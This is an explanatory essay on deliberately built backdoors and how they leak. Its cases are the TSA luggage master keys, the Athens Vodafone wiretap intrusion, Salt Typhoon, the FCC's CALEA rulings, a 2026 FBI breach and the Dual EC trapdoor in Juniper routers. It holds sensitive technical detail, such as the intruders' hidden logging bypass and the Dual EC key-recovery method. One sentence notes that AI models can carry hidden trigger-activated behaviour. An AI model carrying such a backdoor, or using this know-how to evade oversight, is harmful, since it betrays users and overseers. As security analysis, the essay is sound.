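# Deliberate backdoors in monitoring and security systems, and how they reach people they were not meant for

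## What deliberate backdoors are and what counts as a leak

A deliberate backdoor is a way into a system that its maker or a government built in, or left in, on purpose. Telephone networks contain functions for police wiretaps, and equipment makers keep maintenance passwords for machines they have already sold. In each case, somebody decided which people or organizations should have access. These are the intended users, and the problem arises when someone else gets in the same way. A suitcase lock shows most of how this happens, without any computing.

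### The luggage locks

In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports, began screening every checked bag, and its officers cut off locks that kept them from opening bags. The first locks designed to avoid this went on sale that November, according to Travel Sentry's *Our Story*, a history of the organisation that sets the standard for most of them. The traveller opens the lock with a combination or a private key, and the officer opens it with one of a few master keys. The TSA (2014) explained to travellers that officers must be able to inspect bags, and that with a master key they may not have to cut the lock. An officer who opens a bag leaves a printed notice inside.

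Consumerist's *Leaked Photo Leads To 3-D Printed Copies Of TSA's Master Keys* (2015) recounts that the Washington Post published a photograph of seven master keys in a November 2014 article about baggage. The picture drew little attention until the following August, when lockpicking enthusiasts began sharing it. The Post took it down, but it had already spread. According to The Intercept (2015), hackers inspired by the photograph then found a 2008 guide to the keys, with more detailed images, on Travel Sentry's own website. A researcher using the name Xylitol turned those images into files for 3D printers, and several people showed that keys printed in cheap plastic worked. Engadget's *Anyone can now print out all TSA master keys* (2016) reports that a group reproduced the last remaining master key a year later. It belonged to a rival manufacturer, Safe Skies, and the group had no photograph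 of it, so they worked from locks they had bought.

Like every deliberate backdoor, the scheme has a lock, a secret, custodians and a rule of use. The secret here is the pattern of the key's teeth. A custodian is a person or body that holds a key, password or exploit on which the access depends. The custodians here include Travel Sentry and every officer with a key ring. There are now a great many of them, since according to Travel Sentry's *TSA Lock®* the locks are in use with security agencies in more than 80 countries. The rule of use is to open a bag only for inspection, lock it again and leave the notice. The notice is a crude audit log, meaning a record of who used an access point, when and for what. It is missing whenever someone ignores the rule, as a thief with a copied key would.

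It is far less clear how much harm followed. The TSA told The Intercept that the locks were "peace of mind" devices and that the copies posed no threat to aviation security. Travel Sentry told the British consumer group Which? that the leak had no perceptible impact on travellers' property, because most luggage thieves use force. This argument has some merit, since Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, has said he sometimes picks his own lock because that is quicker than finding the key. But neither the TSA nor Travel Sentry offered theft figures. *How thieves can unlock your luggage* (Laughlin, 2019) reported that the leaked templates still worked in Which?'s own test and that shops were still selling bags with the same locks. Travel Sentry has since passed one billion products sold.

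The leak is certain, but the damage has not been measured. A leak can happen even if nobody loses anything as a result. It occurs when the access, or what the access yields, reaches anyone other than an intended user, or when an intended user uses the access for a forbidden purpose.

### Secrecy or purpose

Some definitions would not count the luggage lock as a backdoor. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a backdoor in its glossary as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, and does not mention intent. *Backdoor* (Zdziarski, 2016) proposes three tests that a backdoor must meet: it subverts the purposes disclosed to the owner, it runs without the owner's consent, and an undisclosed party controls it. *Backdoors* (Thomas and Francillon, 2018) also requires that the end-user not know about it. Buyers of an approved lock can read on its packaging that the TSA can open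 it, so the lock meets none of these definitions, and neither would a wiretap function that a published law requires.

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US policy body, used a broader definition, which the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces: "an intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access to a computer system". This definition depends on purpose and applies whether or not the mechanism is secret. Zdziarski wanted a test that could settle accusations against manufacturers, and disclosure matters a great deal for that purpose, but it matters much less for leaks. Travellers knew about the master keys for over a decade, and that knowledge did not stop people from copying them.

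Hidden code that an attacker slips into somebody else's software is also a backdoor. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on detecting such code, lists cases in widely used open-source programs, including PHP and xz. These cases are not leaks, because the access was hostile from the start and had no legitimate holder to leak from.

### Five forms of access

An interception function is the part of a network's equipment used for lawful interception, which is wiretapping under legal authority. An operator enters a target's number, and the exchange sends the police a copy of each call. Because the tapping software is already there, an outsider who gains administrative control of the equipment needs very little else to tap calls. Intruders used such a function in the Athens wiretaps of 2004 and 2005.

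A weakened cipher keeps out most people but contains a mathematical weakness that lets anyone who knows a certain secret decrypt the data. *Nobody But Us* (Buchanan, 2017) gives the example of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) placed a backdoor. An outsider needs the encrypted traffic and must then learn the secret or find a way to substitute a new one. Weakening the cipher is one way to provide exceptional access, a built-in means for authorities to read encrypted data. Another is key escrow, which leaves the cipher strong and deposits the decryption keys with a third party, who releases them under set conditions. An outsider then targets the stored keys.

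An exploit is code or a method that uses a flaw to get into a system. A zero-day is a flaw, or an exploit for it, that the software's maker does not yet know about. Because no fix exists, even an owner who installs every update has a hard time keeping an intruder out. A retained exploit is one whose holder keeps the flaw secret to keep using it. To use the exploit, an outsider needs either a copy of the code, which is not tied to its first owner, or enough skill and luck to find the same flaw.

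A privileged account is a login with more rights than ordinary users have, such as a maintenance login on a router or a police officer's login to a database. To use one, an outsider needs the password, a session somebody left open, or an account holder who is willing to help.

The remaining form is a trigger or control inside a product. Thomas and Francillon divide this kind of backdoor into an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. One D-Link router they analysed took in web requests from the network (the input source) and compared the browser name in each request with a fixed string (the trigger). If the two matched, the router skipped the password check (the payload) and treated the visitor as a logged-in user (the privileged state). An outsider needs only the string, which is stored in every unit sold. To use a control such as a remote off-switch, an outsider needs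 the means to issue a valid command, usually a cryptographic key. In AI models, a trigger is an input that activates behaviour deliberately hidden in the model.

The forms overlap at the edges. A maintenance password fixed in a router's software is a privileged account and a trigger at once.

### How access leaks

Six routes cover the ways in which access reaches the wrong people:

- Takeover of the function: an outsider gains control of the equipment and runs the built-in access for private ends.
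- Replacement of the key: an outsider leaves the mechanism in place and swaps in a different secret, so that it now opens for someone else.
- Discovery of the weakness: someone studies the product and works out the flaw or the secret unaided.
- Theft or sale: someone takes the key, password or exploit from a custodian, or a custodian sells it.
- Copying from observed use: someone sees the access at work, or sees the key itself, and reproduces it.
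- Misuse or sharing by authorised people: an intended user looks up a neighbour, lends out a login or publishes what should have stayed private.

The luggage keys leaked by at least three of these routes. The newspaper photograph let people copy keys seen in use, Travel Sentry put its own guide online, and the Safe Skies key was worked out by studying the product. Closing one route would not have saved the scheme. In August 2015, while the photograph was still spreading, the security firm TrustedSec pointed out in *TSA Master Key Duplication* (2015) that nobody needed it, because anyone could work out a master key from a lock bought in a shop, so a stricter rule about photographers would at most have delayed the copying.

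### Why institutions want it, and "nobody but us"

Institutions ask for such access because some of their work is hard to do without it. Investigators want to read what suspects write. In 2015 the FBI's director, James Comey, was pressing technology companies for a way into encrypted devices, and in February 2016 the bureau sought a court order to make Apple help it bypass the security of Apple's firmware. Apple and Google resisted, arguing that any such opening would weaken protection for all their customers. Manufacturers want to be able to repair equipment when the customer has lost the password. Zdziarski's examples include an undocumented diagnostics service that bypasses a user's encryption to make repairs easier.

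Inspectors have perhaps the most sympathetic case for a backdoor. The TSA will open a suspicious bag whatever lock is on it, so without a master key, it would use bolt cutters. A master key spares the lock, but unlike bolt cutters, it leaves no mark that the owner can see, and it opens every lock of the same pattern.

Intelligence agencies have the most developed answer to the worry about leaks. It is NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", the belief that only the holder of a flaw or backdoor can use it. In Buchanan's account of the reasoning, the United States wants to read its adversaries' messages and protect its own, but both sides now use the same phones, operating systems and ciphers. If it blocks the simpler methods of interception and keeps only those too difficult or inaccessible for anyone else, it can in theory do both. It has real advantages in the cables that carry much of the world's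 traffic, the large technology companies within reach of its courts, and the NSA's mathematicians and computers. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness that still takes "four acres" of supercomputers to exploit. In his view, the agency has no ethical or legal duty to get a flaw like that patched.

Buchanan cites an estimate of what it would cost to overcome such a barrier. Many systems that use the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key, rely on the same large prime number. A machine that could crack one such prime a year would cost several hundred million dollars, and cracking the first would open about two-thirds of the world's virtual private networks.

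NOBUS is most convincing in cases like this one, where the barrier is a resource, such as a supercomputer, that nobody can copy from a photograph. When the barrier is a piece of knowledge, such as a password or an undisclosed flaw, the whole capability may fit in a small file. NOBUS then depends on no rival finding the same thing and no custodian ever losing it. Buchanan thinks the approach worked well for a time, but he asks how an agency could establish that another country can't develop the same method, and he argues that the era of relying on it is ending. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, goes further and argues that because everyone uses the same software, either everyone is more secure or everyone is more vulnerable. That seems too strong for Hayden's four acres, but about right for a flaw that one person with a laptop can exploit.

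### Deliberate backdoors and accidental flaws

Most security flaws are mistakes. To distinguish these from backdoors, Thomas and Francillon compare the system the developer designed, the system that runs, and the system the user expects. An intentional backdoor is in the design and the running system but not in what the user expects, while an accidental vulnerability is only in the running system. Thomas and Francillon place deniable backdoors between the two. These look like ordinary bugs, but the circumstances suggest that somebody wanted them there. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) calls backdoors disguised in this way "bugdoors".

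Examining the code cannot settle such a case, because a planted bug and an honest one can be identical, so investigators need other evidence. Version records can expose a change that nobody approved, as they did in 2003 when someone tried and failed to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. Investigators can also ask whether a change had any legitimate reason. Real backdoors are often cruder. Thomas and Francillon analyzed eleven found in actual products and judged none of them deniable.

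The distinction between deliberate and accidental backdoors is unclear in two cases. One is the test account that developers create for their own use and forget to remove before the product ships. *ROSA* counts a "forgotten debug access" as an unintentional backdoor, and many manufacturers offer this explanation when someone finds one. Thomas and Francillon would still class a fixed login that bypasses the normal check as intentional, since a programmer wrote it for that purpose. The classifications differ because somebody meant to create the account, but perhaps nobody meant to ship it. A better guide is whether the maker removes the account after learning of it, since an account that stays in the next version is there on purpose.

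The other is the accidental flaw that an agency finds and keeps to itself. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), responding to reports that the NSA had inserted weaknesses into security software, said it would have been "one thing" if the agency had only exploited flaws it discovered. The distinction is fair, because an inserted flaw would not otherwise exist, whereas a found flaw is open to rivals whether or not the agency knows about it. Still, the agency could have told the maker and chose not to. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2017) makes disclosure the priority unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. When officials invoke that exception, they deliberately leave an accidental flaw in place.

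## Wiretap systems taken over by outsiders

Agencies say little about most of the backdoors they rely on, but the existence of interception functions is public because published laws require phone companies to have them. A foreign intelligence service therefore knows that the functions exist and which companies run them, and only has to find a way to reach them. Intruders did so at a Greek mobile operator in 2004 and at American carriers about twenty years later. In 2026, intruders reached the FBI's own store of surveillance records.

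### How an exchange taps a call

A mobile phone encrypts a call only as far as the nearest base station. Inside the operator's core network, the call travels unencrypted through a switch, the computer that connects one line to another, which is the easiest place to copy it. In *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 reconstruction that draws on parliamentary depositions, Prevelakis and Spinellis explain how calls are copied on the AXE, a switch made by the Swedish company Ericsson.

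A police officer obtains a warrant from a court and presents it to the phone company. An employee there enters the target's number in a form in the interception management system (IMS), which stores and logs the request. A second piece of software inside the exchange, the remote-control equipment subsystem (RES), does the tapping. When the target makes a call, the RES copies the conversation into a second data stream and sends the copy to a phone line the police use.

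The IMS keeps a list of the taps that somebody has requested, and the RES keeps a list of the taps that are running. Every legitimate tap starts with a request, so an auditor who finds a tap listed in the RES but not in the IMS has probably found an illegal one. However, the copying function does not check for a warrant. It copies the calls of any number it receives, so the safeguard works only if every instruction arrives through the IMS.

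### What US law requires of carriers

Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994 because it feared that new technology would stop investigators from intercepting calls even with a court order. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, summarises the act in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). Under section 103, a carrier must be able to intercept a given subscriber's communications and collect call-identifying information, the dialling and signalling data that show where a call came from and where it went. It must be able to deliver both to the government. It must do all this unobtrusively, while protecting other people's communications and any information about the surveillance itself.

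The act does not let the police dictate how carriers design their equipment, and a carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as compliant. In 2005 the FCC extended these duties to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network.

Section 105 requires a carrier to ensure that interception within its "switching premises" begins only with a court order or other lawful authority, and only when one of the carrier's own employees actively intervenes. The police therefore cannot start a tap by themselves from their own offices. This is a sensible protection against police who exceed their powers. It is less clear whether Congress was also thinking of foreign hackers, and the FCC later gave opposite answers to that question within a single year.

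### Athens, 2004–05

In early 2003, technicians at Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, upgraded its switches to a new release of Ericsson's AXE software that included the RES, as Ericsson noted in a letter accompanying the upgrade. Vodafone had not bought Ericsson's management software, so its exchanges now had the function that copies calls but not the program that records requests for it.

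In June and early August 2004, somebody registered fourteen mobile phones that later received the copied calls. The intruders installed their own software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August. They began entering target numbers on 9 August, four days before the Athens Olympics opened. They added a fourth exchange in October but did not use it for monitoring at the time.

Phone switches have to run for years without a restart, so Ericsson designed the AXE to accept changes while running. Its software consisted of about 1,760 blocks of code, each with a small area reserved for corrections. To change what a block does, a technician replaces one instruction with a jump to the correction area and puts the new code there. The intruders did this to 29 blocks. Their code called the RES without going through any management software, and the RES copied each targeted call to one of the fourteen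 "shadow" phones. The code also sent those phones text messages with the location and other details of each call.

The intruders put much of their ingenuity into hiding the taps. An exchange normally records each tapped number in an official register, but the rogue code kept the numbers in a separate part of the memory. It also altered the command that lists active blocks so that technicians would not see the ones involved in interception. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that it falsified the checksums, the short codes that technicians use to tell whether software has changed. The intruders also built a backdoor of their own. If someone typed a harmless command followed by six spaces, the exchange stopped logging, suppressed the alarm that should have followed and accepted interception commands.

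An ordinary audit would probably have missed the illegal taps even if Vodafone had owned the management software. Such an audit compares the software's list of taps with the exchange's list, and the illegal taps were in neither. The comparison is good at catching an employee who sets up a tap without a warrant, but it depends on the exchange's list being accurate, and the intruders had changed the exchange. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend a separate monitoring computer that runs its own software. They also suggest searching the call records for numbers that receive a call whenever certain other numbers do, which might have exposed the shadow phones months earlier.

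The intruders tapped about 100 phones. Their targets included the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens and senior naval staff. They also tapped the phones of peace activists, journalists and an employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls anyone listened to.

The intruders exposed their operation when they updated their software on 24 January 2005. The update interfered with text messages arriving from another operator, and the undelivered messages set off an automatic failure report. Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the fault. Ericsson's investigators searched the dumps, the copies a switch regularly makes of all its programs and data, and found two areas containing phone numbers. They then found the rogue code, the equivalent of about 6,500 lines, and told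 Vodafone on 4 March.

Vodafone's technicians isolated the code on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. This stopped the tapping, but the police could no longer locate the shadow phones while they were in use. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal almost certainly alerted the culprits. The culprits may have known sooner, since the chronology printed with the article shows no further calls from the shadow phones from 4 March onward, the day Ericsson reported its discovery. That could be a coincidence, or somebody who knew about the investigation could have warned them.

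Other evidence disappeared through ordinary housekeeping:

- The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, because Vodafone gave billing data priority on the same disks.
- In July 2005, with the investigation under way, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that gave access to the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped the access logs, and Vodafone had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.
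- Vodafone destroyed the visitor books from one exchange when their six-month retention period ran out. According to a state report, the last person to access the exchange at the time of the failed messages had a visitor's badge.

In December 2006 the Greek authority for communications privacy fined Vodafone €76 million. Identifying the intruders proved harder. They needed rare knowledge of AXE programming, but Intracom, a contractor in Athens, had been writing AXE software for Ericsson for 15 years, and one of the four exchanges was on its campus. Vodafone's head of network planning, Costas Tsalikidis, died on 9 March 2005, apparently by suicide, though his family disputes this. Investigators never established a connection between his death and the intrusion. Another theory is that an American intelligence agency was responsible, partly because of where the phones were in relation to US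 embassy property. Greek authorities took that theory seriously enough to issue an arrest warrant in 2015 for a former CIA officer who had served at the embassy.

The intruders did not have to write code to copy calls, because that function was built in. The rest of the job was still hard, and few groups in the world could have done it. Vodafone bore this risk without any benefit, since it had received the RES as part of a general upgrade and lacked the software to use it lawfully. It ordered that software in the autumn of 2005, after the scandal.

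### Salt Typhoon

The American case is much larger, and the public knows far less about it. It involves Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a group of hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. On 13 November 2024, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, most of them in government or politics, and copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders. The FBI (2025) repeated these three findings that April, when it asked the public for tips about the people responsible.

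The third finding, on lawful interception, is vaguely worded. It could cover the court orders, the targets' phone numbers, or the calls and data the carriers collected for the police. Reuters' *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon* reports that US officials accused the hackers of stealing "telephone audio intercepts" along with many call records, which suggests that they obtained at least some content.

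The White House confirmed on 27 December 2024 that a ninth American carrier had been hacked, according to Tucker's *A 9th telecoms firm has been hit* (2024). Reuters reports that the nine include Verizon, AT&T, T-Mobile and Lumen. Two of these, AT&T and Verizon, have acknowledged the intrusion. AT&T said that the hackers were after information about foreign intelligence and that its networks were now clear (Bloomberg, *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack*, 2024). Verizon said that it had contained the incident and that the hackers had compromised a "small percentage" of customer call records (CRN, *Verizon Says It Has 'Contained The Cyber Incident'*).

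Such assurances are hard to check. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said officials would probably never learn the full extent of the intrusion because the hackers had erased logs and many companies had not kept adequate ones. Vodafone caused the same difficulty in Athens, on a much smaller scale, by keeping logs for only five days. Senator Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, does not accept that the hackers have gone. In the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*, he complains of agencies' conflicting assessments and says that those who believe the hackers are out have not shown him why.

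### Whether the wiretap function was the way in

The Salt Typhoon hackers reportedly targeted the wiretap systems of American phone companies, but they may not have entered the networks through those systems. The Record's *US agencies confirm Beijing-linked telecom breach involving call records of politicians, wiretaps* recounts that the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times had described hackers breaching AT&T, Verizon and Lumen and specifically targeting their wiretap systems. The common belief that China got in through the backdoor Congress had ordered goes back to these first press reports.

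Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024) reports that a senior FBI official confirmed in a December 2024 briefing that the hackers had accessed the CALEA environment. The official said it was not necessarily their first point of entry in every case. Forensic analysis of two victims showed that the hackers explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system and the devices around it. The official also said that wiretaps were only one of several targets.

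Officials' disclosures about the hackers' methods also suggest more ordinary routes. The FCC states that the hackers used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, not zero-days. In guidance published in December 2024, American and allied agencies said that the hackers often targeted features of Cisco equipment, and advised carriers to set stronger passwords and manage their devices over a separate network. Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* mentions flaws in Cisco routers and in equipment from the security firm Fortinet, products that are not made for wiretapping.

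A House committee reported in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned carriers barred from the US market had kept equipment in American data centres, and that these links may have given Salt Typhoon another way in. The evidence for this route seems weaker. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of the firms' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, which shows that traffic passed through it but not that the hackers broke in there.

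So the popular claim is wrong for two of the victims and unproven for the others. But once the hackers were inside, the interception systems did give them access to the court-ordered information those systems exist to handle. The call records would have been there even if CALEA had never passed, because carriers generate them for billing. The hackers may have obtained the private communications by using the carriers' tapping functions to listen to politicians, as the intruders in Athens did, or by copying the traffic elsewhere in the network. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* attributes the targeting of Donald Trump's and JD Vance's calls to the hackers' access to interception systems, but the FBI and CISA listed the two findings separately and did not connect them.

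The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (January 2025) noted that the government had not disclosed the hackers' methods or the specific systems they targeted, and it attributed the reports about wiretap systems to the press.

### The FCC's ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the FCC ruled that section 105 of CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. The commission reasoned that because the statute requires carriers to "ensure" that interception happens "only" with lawful authority, they must also prevent interception by people who have none. It thought carriers were unlikely to meet this duty without basic precautions such as changing default passwords and requiring a second proof of identity at login. A carrier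 that failed to patch known flaws would also appear to fall short. Alongside the ruling, the FCC proposed rules that would have made a wide range of communications companies draw up and follow cybersecurity plans.

The carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to withdraw the ruling, and it did so on 20 November 2025 by two votes to one. The new majority argued that Section 105 covers only interception within a carrier's switching premises, whereas the January ruling applied to the entire network. It added that most courts take "interception" to mean acquiring a communication in transit, which excludes stored data. It also held that the FCC could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, not by announcing what the statute meant. Finally, it called the ruling vague and inflexible, and preferred the voluntary commitments that carriers had made since the attacks, including faster patching and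 tighter access controls.

Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented, arguing that voluntary cooperation had not prevented Salt Typhoon and that agreements without enforcement would not prevent the next attack. The majority had listed cybersecurity rules that carriers already face under securities law and state law. Gomez replied that none of these had dealt with the weaknesses the hackers used.

The majority's reading of "switching premises" is probably better, since the January ruling did stretch the phrase. But limiting the duty to those premises makes little sense as a way to protect interception systems. According to the FBI official, the hackers moved into the CALEA systems from elsewhere in the network. The FCC had warned of this in the January ruling, saying that well-protected switches remain vulnerable inside an unsecured network. The narrow definition of interception leaves a similar gap,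 because a stored list of wiretap targets is not a call in transit. Section 103 does require carriers to protect information about the government's surveillance, which might offer a firmer legal basis for a new rule, but the FCC withdrew its proposed rules together with the ruling.

Since then, Congress has been considering a voluntary approach. *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill of September 2026 that would set out best practices and provide for independent certification. Two months later, a lawsuit revealed a June 2022 report that CISA had commissioned and then withheld for four years. Reuters quotes its finding that American phone networks contained "major structural vulnerabilities" and that attackers could compromise them from anywhere in the world. Senator Ron Wyden argues that if the agency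 had published the report promptly, Congress could have imposed security standards early enough to prevent Salt Typhoon. This assumes Congress would have acted faster than it usually does, but the warning came two years before the attacks became public.

### The FBI breach of February 2026

Carriers send the results of their surveillance to the police, so the police hold a copy too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed abnormal activity on one of its unclassified systems. According to Nextgov/FCW, the system stores data from pen registers and trap-and-trace devices, which record whom a target communicates with but not what anyone says. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) adds that it held personal information about people under investigation. An earlier CNN report, *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026), described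 the system more broadly, as one the bureau uses to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence warrants.

The FBI said that the intruders got in through a third party, which Thomas identifies as a vendor. It also told Congress that they had entered through a commercial internet provider's infrastructure. The FBI did not publicly name the provider or say whether it was the same company as the vendor. Either way, the intruders apparently did not have to break through the FBI's defences from the open internet, because they came in over a connection to an outside company.

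People familiar with the notice to Congress told Nextgov/FCW that the intrusion had exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets. The Justice Department classed it as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. That label applies when an intrusion could demonstrably harm national security, foreign relations or the economy, or when it puts personal information at significant risk. The agency must notify Congress within seven days of applying it. The FBI had first told Congress on 4 March that it was investigating suspicious activity, and it publicly confirmed the classification on 3 April. It had not then said how long the intruders were in the system or how much they took.

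Several news organisations, citing officials, named China as the suspect, but the FBI accused nobody in its statement and Nextgov/FCW could not confirm the link. On 19 February, two days after the bureau noticed the intrusion, an FBI cyber official warned that Salt Typhoon remained a broad threat (CyberScoop, 2026), but this does not show that the group was responsible for the intrusion.

Later reports concern other systems. In September 2026 a criminal group called ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen FBI personnel data. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stolen FBI data reveals employees' roles in intelligence and surveillance*, found that the data exposed analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. In December IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* relayed a New York Times report that officials had become more confident of Chinese involvement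 in several intrusions, including one at the National Crime Information Center, an FBI database separate from the system breached in February. The hackers in these cases used Artex, an open-source AI tool originally built for cyber defence. No published evidence ties either incident to the February breach.

### Why a list of targets is worth stealing

Spies had shown interest in such lists well before Salt Typhoon. In January 2010 Google announced that intruders operating from China had broken into its systems the previous year, stolen intellectual property and tried to read the email of human rights activists. In May 2013 the Washington Post, citing unnamed current and former US officials, reported that the intruders had also reached a database with years of information about surveillance orders served on Google. The officials believed that China wanted to find out which of its operatives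 the United States was watching. Google did not confirm that the intruders had reached the database.

The reasoning they attributed to China is that an intelligence service knows the phone numbers and email accounts its own agents use, so it can search a stolen list for them. If it finds any, it can bring those agents home before the FBI arrests them, or leave them in place and have them pass along false information for the FBI to collect. John Fokker, a former Dutch police official who now works for the security company Trellix, told Nextgov/FCW that the data from the FBI breach could show a rival service whom to cut ties with or bring back.

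The other seventeen agents benefit too, though less. Their absence from the list is some evidence that nobody suspects them, but not proof, because the FBI may be watching them by other means or keeping their records on a classified system.

Nextgov/FCW points out that phone numbers do not necessarily reveal who the targets are. This gives an ordinary suspect some protection if a criminal steals the list, but an intelligence service can recognize the number of a phone it gave its agent. Pen-register data reveal more than a bare list because they show whom each target called. A rival can use these records to work out how much of a network the investigators have uncovered. If the entries are dated, it can also estimate when the investigators first became suspicious, and perhaps who or what tipped them off.

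Call recordings are harder to obtain and use than a list of phone numbers, which is small enough for a thief to copy in a single visit. In Athens, the intruders needed fourteen phones and software that kept running for months, and they were discovered only because they had to update the software. Someone also has to listen to the calls.

The damage from these thefts is hard to estimate. Many entries in a police surveillance system presumably concern drug dealing or fraud and don't interest foreign intelligence services, and a government that has lost a spy case this way has good reason not to announce it. The FBI can replace a stolen password and close the intruders' way in, but a target who has learned of the surveillance will still know about it. Investigators therefore have to allow for the possibility, in every case on the list, that the target knows.

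## Weakened encryption that outsiders broke or re-keyed

In 2012 somebody took control of a weakness in the encryption of network equipment from the American company Juniper Networks by changing little more than one number. Juniper unknowingly shipped the altered number to customers for the next three years. The intruders in Athens, by contrast, had to write thousands of lines of code to use a wiretap function for themselves.

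The number was a setting in Dual EC (Dual_EC_DRBG in full), the NSA's random-number generator. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers. True randomness is slow to collect, so a generator starts from a short secret, its internal state, and stretches it into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys, however strong the cipher is.

### The hidden relation in Dual EC

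Dual EC uses an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding k copies of a point P gives the point kP. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* explains that a computer can calculate kP quickly even when k is enormous. Finding k from P and kP takes exponentially longer on a well-chosen curve. The number k is called the discrete logarithm, and much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding it.

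The standard publishes the curve and two points on it, P and Q. The only secret is the state, a 256-bit number s. In each round the generator multiplies both points by s and keeps the x-coordinates, which the notation x( ) stands for:

output: r = x(sQ)

next state: s′ = x(sP)

The Dual EC random number generator drops two of the 32 bytes of a value r and outputs the other 30. An outsider who sees r would have to solve a discrete logarithm to get the generator's internal state, s, so the design looks safe.

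The danger comes from a number d for which P = dQ. Somebody who knows d can take an output, reconstruct the point sQ from its x-coordinate, and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The x-coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so anyone who knows d can use a single output to run the generator forward and predict all later numbers. Such a d always exists on this curve, and Dual EC is secure only if nobody knows it. An outsider can't practically calculate d from P and Q, but whoever chooses the points can pick a secret number first and calculate one point from the other.

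NIST published its first draft of the standard in 2005. According to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013), academic cryptographers had to analyse it from scratch and soon noticed some beginner's mistakes. Microsoft cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson described the attack that uses d at a conference in 2007, a year after NIST adopted the standard.

Ordinary whole numbers are enough to show the trick. Replace the curve with powers modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23, and replace "multiply the point by s" with "raise the number to the power s". Let Q = 5 and d = 3. Then P = 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 10. The designer publishes 5 and 10 and keeps the 3. Suppose the generator's state is now 4:

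- The generator outputs 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4. (With numbers this small, it is a coincidence that the output equals the state.)
- Its next state is 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18.
- An eavesdropper sees only the output, 4, and calculates 4³ = 64, which also leaves 18.

The eavesdropper now has the state and can calculate the next output, 5¹⁸, which leaves 6, before the generator produces it. The method works because (5⁴)³ and (5³)⁴ are the same number. In this example anyone could find d by trying powers of 5 until one leaves 10. On P-256, the curve that Juniper used, finding d takes about 2¹²⁸ steps with the best published methods.

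### How Juniper's routers exposed the output

Juniper's NetScreen devices connect offices over virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic sent over the internet. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the history of the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. They did not have Juniper's source code, so they worked backwards from dozens of versions of the finished software.

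In October 2008 Juniper released ScreenOS 6.2, in which it made five relevant changes:

- It began to use Dual EC, with a point Q of its own, to supply starting values to an older generator, X9.31.
- It supplied new starting values on every call, where the previous version had done so every 10,000 calls.
- It let two routines share a loop counter and a block of memory for output.
- It lengthened its nonces, the random values that each side sends in the open when a VPN connection begins, from 20 bytes to 32.
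- It started generating nonces in advance and keeping them in a queue.

Dual EC was supposed to supply starting values for X9.31, which would scramble them before the router used the result. An eavesdropper would then never have seen raw Dual EC output, and knowing d would have been useless. But the routine that called Dual EC also set the shared counter to 32, the value at which the X9.31 loop stops. The loop never ran, so the router used the raw Dual EC output still in the shared memory.

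The bug is hard to see. Several experienced researchers who already suspected the routine missed it until Willem Pinckaers pointed out the shared variable on Twitter. An accredited laboratory had also certified ScreenOS under a federal standard without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

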